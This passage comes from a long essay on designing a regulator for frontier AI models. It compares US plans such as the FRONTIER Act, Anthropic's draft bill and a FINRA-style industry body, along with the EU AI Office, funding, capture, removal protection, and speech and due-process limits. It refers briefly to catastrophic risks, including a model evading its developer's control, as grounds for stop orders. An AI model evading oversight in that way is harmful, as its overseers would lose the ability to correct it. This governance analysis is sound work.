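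In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees that the Commission had set for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had put its calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. A levy for the AI Office would need a clear legal basis from the start, which the AI Act doesn't provide.

Congress decides how much the SEC may spend, and the agency then adjusts a small charge on share sales to bring in the same amount. This takes the cost off taxpayers but doesn't speed up the annual budget, so an AI regulator funded this way should also have an emergency reserve. About $20 million would pay for 12 unplanned reviews. Some American plans would leave even more to the companies by having the industry fund a standards body.

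### Borrowing other people's experts

A regulator can use experts it doesn't employ. The AI Office can call on its scientific panel of 60 experts and appoint outsiders to test a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports it, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos. But the panel's members have other jobs, so the Office cannot count them as 60 full-time reviewers. Christoph says few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. If a regulator, the developers and the auditing firms all recruit from this small group, hiring contractors mostly moves the same people from one employer to another.

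The closest equivalents to resident inspectors work under private arrangements with AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

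These evaluators can see things that a government tester usually cannot, such as how a company uses a model internally before release. The AI Office's authority is weakest over this internal use. Six people working 200 days a year also provide 1,200 person-days, equal to more than three full reviews in the example, at no cost to taxpayers.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. AI companies, however, can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. METR also works at both companies, so losing one arrangement after a critical report would give it reason to worry about the other.

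A law could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators who are chosen by the regulator and paid through it. Evaluators would need a right to tell the regulator about a danger immediately, without first clearing the text with the company, because a report delayed by redaction is of little use when a release is only days away.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. A congressional investigation of the 737 MAX found that some Boeing employees in this role knew of problems and did not tell the agency. An AI regulator that borrows most of its reviewers should therefore keep enough of its own to repeat a sample of the borrowed reviewers' work and to recognise a bad answer.

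AI tools could reduce everyone's work. They can search a long safety case for contradictions, write new versions of a test and read records of an agent's actions that are too long for any human team to finish. If they halved the time specialists spent on each review, the regulator in the example could employ 36 fewer people and save $9 million a year, or handle twice as many reviews with the same staff. The second option seems more valuable, given the queues.

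The best AI tools for reviewing safety cases come from the companies under review. A regulator that used a developer's current model to assess its next one might miss flaws the two models shared, and would be sending confidential material through a system the company ran. It could instead use a competitor's model, or run a downloadable one on its own computers and accept somewhat weaker results. Either way, it could measure how far to trust the tool by planting errors in old safety cases and counting how many the tool found. If the tool found 90 out of 100, a human would still have to look for the kinds of error it missed, which would probably be the subtle ones.

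## Rival American plans for who should hold the power

Congress has to decide who the regulator is before it can pay for one. At the start of December 2026 there were several rival plans in Washington, and none had become law. Depending on the plan, the power to stop a dangerous model would go to the head of a new agency, a federal judge, the Commerce Secretary or the director of a body that the AI companies fund.

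Two of the best-known plans come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies the regulator would supervise. The table compares a bill Anthropic drafted in October, Hassabis's proposal, the main House bill and the Trump administration's current approach.

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act, July text | No new agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
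| **Who decides** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An industry body under federal supervision | The Commerce Secretary | Whichever officials have a usable law |
| **Approval before release** | None | A review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first | None | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days |
| **What they can order** | Suspension of a model | It could coordinate a slowdown | Limits on training, release or internal use | Whatever existing law allows, such as export controls |
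| **Who pays** | Developers pay their evaluators | The industry | Developers pay their assessors and a registration fee | Taxpayers |
| **State law** | Federal law overrides some state rules | One national set of rules | Federal law overrides state rules in three areas | State rules stay until Congress acts |

### An aviation-style agency

Amodei made his original proposal on 10 June, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5 and two days before the government forced the model offline. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to go further than Trump's executive order and make testing mandatory. Models above a computation threshold would face tests and outside audits for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*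 (2026) called this an FAA for AI, with the power to block releases from the first day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Amodei's, could not block anything.

The main attraction of Amodei's plan is that the agency would decide before harm occurred, which matters most for models whose weights can't be recalled once released. The plan also doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. But an agency that could block models from its first day would have to start before anyone had written detailed requirements like those that make aircraft approval work. It might approve models on weak evidence or refuse them for reasons it couldn't explain.

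Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first charge has some merit, since a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor can. But a company can want regulation for selfish reasons and still be right that it is needed. For example, aviation leaders urged Congress to pass the first federal air safety law in 1926 because they thought the industry could not grow without it.

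The bill Anthropic circulated in October is much narrower. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could act on its own.

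According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic told reporters that the draft was consistent with its June framework. That is hard to accept, because a regulator that can refuse any model that fails its tests has far more power than one that must prove an imminent catastrophe in court. The June order came between the two proposals. Anthropic had no set way to dispute it, and the draft would prevent a repeat.

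Going to court can be quick, because judges can issue temporary orders within a day. Proving the case would be harder, because officials might have only a two-day-old test result to persuade a judge with no technical training that 50 lives were in imminent danger. In June, though, having to persuade anyone outside the administration might have stopped a weak case at the start.

### An industry body under federal supervision

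Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. It is based on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. Developers would at first submit models to the AI body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

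The idea found support in the government. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it.

An industry-funded body would avoid several problems that hold back government testers. It could pay specialists closer to what AI companies pay, hire them in weeks, and replace an outdated test without a formal rulemaking. It wouldn't have to wait for Congress to pass a budget, and it wouldn't need a new law during its voluntary phase.

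The comparison with FINRA fails partly because an AI body would have far fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one would do it little harm. There may be only five to ten American frontier developers. If five of them shared the cost equally, a company angry about a bad test result could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving. Brokers can't easily leave FINRA, because federal law makes nearly all firms that deal with the public join it. Until Congress passed a similar law for AI, Hassabis's body would be a better-paid version of CAISI, able to warn a developer but not to stop it.

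Competitors who agree to slow down by delaying their products may be breaking antitrust law, so they would probably want an exemption or close government direction. Google would also be among the largest funders of a body that judged its own models and those of its rivals. The plan uses federal supervision to address this conflict of interest, but its effectiveness would depend on whether the supervisor had enough experts to notice a lenient review.

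### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it releases it.
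- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a developer must also hire a private assessor that the Under Secretary has licensed.

The bill therefore licenses the assessors who check the models rather than the models themselves. The assessor sees unredacted records, covers internal use as well as released products, and reports simultaneously to the government and the company at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the assessor has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

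Supporters say this design can change with the technology. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, and Trahan's office has argued that private assessors are more agile than a federal regulator. The bill also gives assessors a good reason to be strict. An assessor loses its licence if it clears a developer whose models turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer ignored its advice. But the developer chooses its assessor, and people harmed by a model can sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

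The assessors also apply an odd standard, under which protection is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched instead had a fixed limit on the chance of mass deaths. Under the bill, a model that promised enormous medical benefits could carry a much higher chance of disaster than one with trivial benefits, and there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

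#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a standard with roughly the same harm thresholds as Anthropic's draft. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the government has to justify the order. Violators face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

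This would have improved on the June order against Anthropic by requiring the order to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and identify any fix that would work. But no ordinary court challenge could begin during the provisional stage, which could last at least twice as long as the 18-day shutdown in June. The Secretary would need to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might again learn of a shutdown through leaks.

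The bill makes this section the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That is meant to rule out another improvised order. But the government's main stated fear in June was that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future Secretary could call this a separate ground and use export controls again.

To issue an order, the Secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under a literal reading, the Secretary needs to show only that the risk exists now, even if the harm is years away, and several models already on sale might meet that test. A court would probably read "imminent" more strictly, in which case an incident like the Hugging Face break-in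 might not justify an order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

#### What the July text gets wrong

The most serious flaw is that the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may never lower them. As algorithms improve, Congress would have to pass another law each time the computation threshold needed to be lowered.

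The timetable is also unrealistic, because the Under Secretary has 180 days to write three sets of rules by notice and comment, and such rules usually take years. Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of the register. A large developer that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI also objects that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

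In November, Trahan was revising the bill to set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department that could issue corrective orders. These orders would fill a large gap in the July text, between receiving a critical report and declaring an emergency, by letting officials make a developer fix a weak safeguard before it led to a crisis. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

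### A narrower power, or a whole department

In November, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would give the government a narrow emergency power. A narrow power is easier to pass and harder to abuse, and both parties might accept it while they argue about licensing. But it would be used late, and a regulator with only an emergency power has no routine way to make a developer improve a poor risk assessment. The AI Kill Switch Act, which lets the Department of Homeland Security issue stop orders, has the same limitation.

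Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. They want a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a pause until the department is staffed. In September they also announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities".

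Every plan except Sanders and Casar's lets companies keep releasing models while officials write tests and hire people, which could take years. If the danger is as great as some company heads say, it makes sense to have the regulator ready first. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, so Sanders and Casar can quote industry leaders in their support.

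But a pause that ends when a department has staff would give the president a great deal of control over it. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it in a week by filling them with loyalists. The definition may also be too broad, because "match" could cover a system that is only as capable as a person, and the bill would need to specify on which tasks. American companies would also stop while foreign ones continued. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a long pause could end the American lead without making the world's most capable models any safer.

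### The case for no new agency

Trump has rejected the whole idea. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

A better argument for their position than either of them gave is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models reliably, so an agency created now could write poor tests into law and then spend years defending them. It would also give large companies more chance to shape the rules against smaller rivals. The government already has powers over exports, fraud and unsafe products, and voluntary testing lets it learn without delaying anyone. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks called the 30-day limit in the June executive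 order "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without postponing releases. He also expected the reviews to cover only models with a real jump in cyber capabilities.

The events of 2026 count heavily against this. The government had no AI regulator, but it still took two models off the market, using export law in a way that lawyers still dispute. It has not published its testing framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A company that wants to avoid regulation might reasonably prefer a licensing system with published requirements, because it could at least read them and appeal.

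### A floor or a ceiling for the states

Three states have acted while Congress debated. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined by the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

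A federal floor would let states add to the national rules, while a ceiling would stop them. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report an incident. If California decided that 24 hours was safer, it could enforce the shorter deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would ban state rules on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it blocked so many state laws.

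The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or reporting incidents, but they could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. The narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, although a state could argue that the obligations in a law already in force aren't "new".

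The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the national rule, even though people elsewhere cannot vote there. Dean Ball, who drafted his own federal statute, argues that a patchwork of state laws also hurts start-ups and "fragments safety practices". There are few qualified evaluators, and some of their time would be wasted if three states each required a separate audit of the same model.

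Supporters of a floor answer that a ceiling works only as well as the federal government enforces it. The FRONTIER Act is particularly weak on this point because it does not delay its override of state law. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The largest could wait to be assessed until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first available assessor, and the licensing rules could take six months. States might therefore lose the power to require audits about 18 months before the federal assessments began.

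Under the sponsors' plan, state attorneys general could receive the reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, so that Washington would not be a "single point of failure", as Trahan's office put it in June. State lawsuits could help if federal officials refused to enforce the rules, but they would not fix rules that were inadequate or never written.

Trahan's November revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This effectively sets a minimum standard, since a developer that obeys the stricter federal law will usually satisfy the weaker state law too. A fairer compromise might be to suspend a state's audit requirement only once federal assessments of the same developers are under way, and to revive it if those assessments stop.

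### What changes in January 2027

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January, and all bills that have not become law by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse. Its sponsors will have to introduce it again, or Trahan will introduce her own version.

Democrats will then control the committees, so they can issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress, and to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. The Commerce Department avoided questions about the June order while Republicans were in charge, and may then have to answer them.

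Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Many Republicans want to limit state rules in exchange for a federal law, so a bill that only sets minimum standards and lets states go further could pass the House easily and then fail. A bill that limits state rules narrowly or temporarily looks more likely to become law, unless Democrats attach their preferred version to a bill that Trump has to sign, such as the annual defence budget.

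Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs oppose it because they would lose influence. In the Senate, the outgoing majority leader, John Thune, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Their work could supply some of the Republican votes.

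The states can move sooner than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and took over the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If several of those states copy Illinois before Congress acts, developers will have more reason to accept a strict federal law, provided it bars states from setting stricter rules.

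## Keeping the regulator independent and within the law

Nearly all of these American plans would give someone the power to take a valuable product away from a company. A president could use that power to punish a critic, or companies could gradually win over the people who hold it. Officials could also fail to act on good evidence of a danger. The remedies for these problems partly conflict. Protecting the regulator from political control leaves fewer people to check whether it has grown too close to industry, and requiring a long procedure before it can stop a model means it will more often act too late.

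### Political misuse

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that AI companies took on more duties in 2026 while nobody defined the government's duties. It argues that the executive can declare a model dangerous without meeting a fixed threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. A president could therefore punish a company for making a model he considered "too woke". Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

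Anthropic sued the government twice in 2026, and one of its customers sued over the June export-control order, so Cato goes too far when it says that companies cannot turn to the courts. But Cato's complaint is fair when officials apply pressure without issuing an order, because a company that obeys an informal request has no decision to challenge. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, the White House said no, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal say. He accepts that the most capable models may need formal review before release, but thinks improvised vetoes are worse because they favour insiders and make planning impossible.

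Anthropic's two lawsuits arose from a dispute with the Defense Department. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of the company's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

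In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that this was illegal and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how weak the government's case was. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security.

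A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in this case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. Two of the three judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if Anthropic meant well. The case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the ruling quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's opinions. The third judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now do the same to any contractor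 that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

Both cases were about military purchasing, and a government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to ban a product. But they show how much can depend on a few words in a definition. A law that let an AI regulator act against any "risk" would give judges little basis for checking its decisions. A safer law would define the danger narrowly and forbid the regulator from considering a company's political views or its disputes over selling to the government.

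### Who can fire the regulator

Congress used to protect some agencies from politics by letting the president remove their heads only for serious failings. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled a 1935 precedent by six votes to three and held that a president may fire at will the officials who exercise executive power on his behalf. The FTC exercises this power by writing binding rules, investigating companies and enforcing the law against them.

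An AI regulator that licensed models or ordered them off the market would be doing much the same, so a president could almost certainly dismiss its head at any time. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who lost the case, said presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. The majority argued that voters can hold a president responsible for officials only if he controls them. This is a reasonable point about decisions as important as stopping a frontier model, but it doesn't help a company the president wants to punish.

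On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while her case continues. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that a five-to-four majority treated the central bank as an exception because of its history and its distance from ordinary politics. Congress could try to model an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve, but a new agency would lack that history. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, read the FTC ruling as a "categorical rule" for any agency that enforces the law against private parties.

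Congress still has some ways to protect the regulator's independence. The Court did not rule out protecting officials who exercise no executive power, so it might accept fixed terms and protection from removal for a scientific panel that tests models but cannot issue orders. CAISI, which lost a director after four days, could have benefited from that protection. Congress could give the power to stop a model to a federal judge, who has life tenure, as in the bill Anthropic drafted. A weaker option is to require the president to explain a dismissal in advance. The law already requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but Trump fired about 17 in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

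The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has a different kind of protection. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. However, the Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign, and the Commission can move the head of the AI Office to another job. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI companies, so it has other reasons to be lenient or harsh with an American developer.

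Turning the Office into a separate agency would make it somewhat more independent of those interests. But since 1958 EU case law has limited how much discretion the EU's institutions can give such bodies. In 2014 the Court of Justice allowed the EU's securities markets agency to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law closely defined when it could do so. A separate AI agency could probably issue stop orders if the law defined that power as closely, but the Commission might have to keep the broader decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable.

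### Capture by the companies

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it supervises, which rarely requires bribery. Developers understand their own models best, so a regulator tends to use their tests and eventually adopt their idea of what is normal. If developers' fees pay for reviews, the regulator's budget depends on them continuing to submit models. Its staff also know that the best-paid jobs in their field are at the companies they are judging.

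Bank supervision provides some of the best evidence of regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, relied on them for information and avoided confrontation. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

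Anthropic has compared the METR evaluators working inside the company to these examiners, whom the banks could not fire. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire it and who pays its pension. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks critical software. The New York examiners would have done well on these tests, so a regulator needs more than formal independence. Moving examiners to a different developer every year or two would help, although they would need time to learn about new models after each move.

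The evidence on how moving to industry jobs affects regulators' decisions is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left to defend companies had, if anything, been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skills. Staff at an AI regulator might behave in either way, depending on their role. Finding a spectacular flaw improves a tester's job prospects, but refusing to approve a release probably doesn't help the official who decides. The people who decide on licences may therefore need stricter rules about their next job than the people who run the tests.

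#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from joining the companies they supervised until some time has passed. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. Such rules fail if nobody enforces them. The European Banking Authority let its executive director, Adam Farkas, leave in 2020 to run a financial lobby group, and the EU's ombudsman found that the authority should have forbidden the move.

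A short ban on former staff joining AI developers could achieve quite a lot. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of task that models can complete triples in about six months, so a tester's knowledge of one developer's unreleased models soon loses much of its value to a rival. Knowledge of the regulator's secret tests stays useful until the regulator replaces them. A long ban would deter specialists who have already accepted lower pay, unless the regulator paid them during it. If 14 of the 72 reviewers in the earlier budget example left each year, paying each of them for six months at an annual salary of $250,000 would cost $1.75 million a year, less than 3% of the $66 million budget.

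#### Fixed terms and declared interests

Officials who serve a single long term don't have to please anyone to be reappointed, but they also know exactly when they will need another job. The AI Office's six-year limit on contracts has this drawback, because experienced staff have to look for work in a field where the main employers are the companies they supervised. Permanent posts would be better for the people who make enforcement decisions. In the United States, a fixed term no longer protects the head of an agency from being fired. Trump fired Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, despite her seven-year term.

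Declaring a conflict of interest is the weakest safeguard on its own. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, published in 2005, advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Federal law goes further than disclosure and bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake. Selling the stake would lift the bar, but a former AI researcher may find shares in a private company hard to sell.

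Mehta would let laboratory staff join government working groups on rotation, but make them step aside when they have a conflict of interest. This works only if there are enough people without conflicts to take their place. If a third of the reviewers came from one developer, none of them could examine that developer's models for some time, so the regulator should limit how many it hires from any one developer.

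### When officials do nothing

Regulators can have strong powers and still hesitate to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Doing nothing is usually easier for a regulator, because people can see the customers angered by an intervention but can't see the disaster it prevented.

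Courts seldom correct a regulator's failure to act. Since 1985, American judges have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In the EU, people can sue the Commission for failing to act, but they normally have to show that the decision it failed to make would have directly concerned them. That would exclude most people whom a dangerous model might harm.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a supervisor's decisions not to act recorded and reviewed. They mention this only in a clause, but the record they propose for a company's decisions could be adapted for supervisors. It includes who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards.

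Suppose the EU's scientific panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert about a model, and the official in charge finds the evidence too weak. At present the Commission can take no further action. Under this proposal, the official would have to sign a statement of reasons, attach the panel's objections and set a date to review the decision. Another body would read this record within, say, a week, and the public would get a summary once publication was safe. The law would have to specify which events require a record, such as a formal alert or a failed test. Otherwise officials could avoid writing one by never formally considering whether to act.

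The reviewer should not work for the regulator. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office would be a good choice, because it answers to Congress and the president cannot fire its head. It could not order the regulator to stop a model, but it could tell Congress if officials dismissed twelve warnings in a row.

Officials may start stopping safe models to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge an official's decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out. That is the right standard, though it will be hard to keep to after a disaster. Reviewing a sample of stop orders as well would help, because officials would then have to defend excessive caution.

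### Whether a licence restricts speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it takes place. A developer refused a licence would probably argue that the refusal was a prior restraint and violated the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, and text that people produce with a model's help. The case for protecting model weights is weaker because they are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

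Supporters of licensing reply that it regulates conduct rather than speech, because safety tests check for behaviour such as hacking or seeking power. This reply is less convincing for a model that explains how to make a biological weapon, because the danger comes from what the model says. Training a model to pass a safety test can also change what it says about unrelated subjects.

The outcome may depend on whether a court decides that the rules target particular content or are neutral about what a model says. Neutral rules need only be substantially related to an important government interest, while rules that target content must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling one. Mark and Scher think licensing could pass even the stricter test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent, upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups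 any training, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The comparison works better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

A licensing system that restricts speech also needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. That burden conflicts with Bengio and colleagues' demand that developers prove their models safe. The two can probably coexist if the developer has to submit the evidence and the regulator has to defend a refusal in court.

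The need for promptness limits the review period. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted 14 days to start a court case and 60 days to finish it when customs officers seized allegedly obscene material. A 30-day review followed by a fast appeal might therefore be acceptable, while a review with no deadline would be at much greater legal risk. Political bias would be the riskiest licensing criterion, and a licensing law should leave it out. Cato reports that the FTC intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice.

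### Authority from Congress and a fair hearing

The Supreme Court expects an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing frontier models would need a new law. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes that the Court has also reduced agencies' power to regulate under unclear statutes and to decide complaints before in-house judges. An AI regulator might therefore have to go to court to collect its larger fines. Going to court would add months or years to a case but wouldn't delay a stop order.

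Congress can still leave the details to the regulator, as long as it provides some guiding principle. The Supreme Court has rarely found that principle missing, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge on that ground to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A law that stated its purpose and limits could probably let the regulator lower a computation threshold without another vote in Congress. Passing such a law may take years. Relying on an old law is quicker at first, but a judge could later cancel every licence the regulator had issued.

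Due process adds a shorter delay. The Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable, unless the matter is urgent. In Anthropic's case, Lin found no urgency that excused skipping these steps, while the judges in Washington accepted a hearing afterwards because the department needed to act quickly. An AI law could require a day or two of notice in most cases and let the regulator act first when a model is already causing serious harm.

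Mark and Scher consider due process a minor risk for licensing, but they want the law to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence has more to lose than one that is still applying, so suspending a licence would probably require more procedure than refusing one.

### How long the courts take

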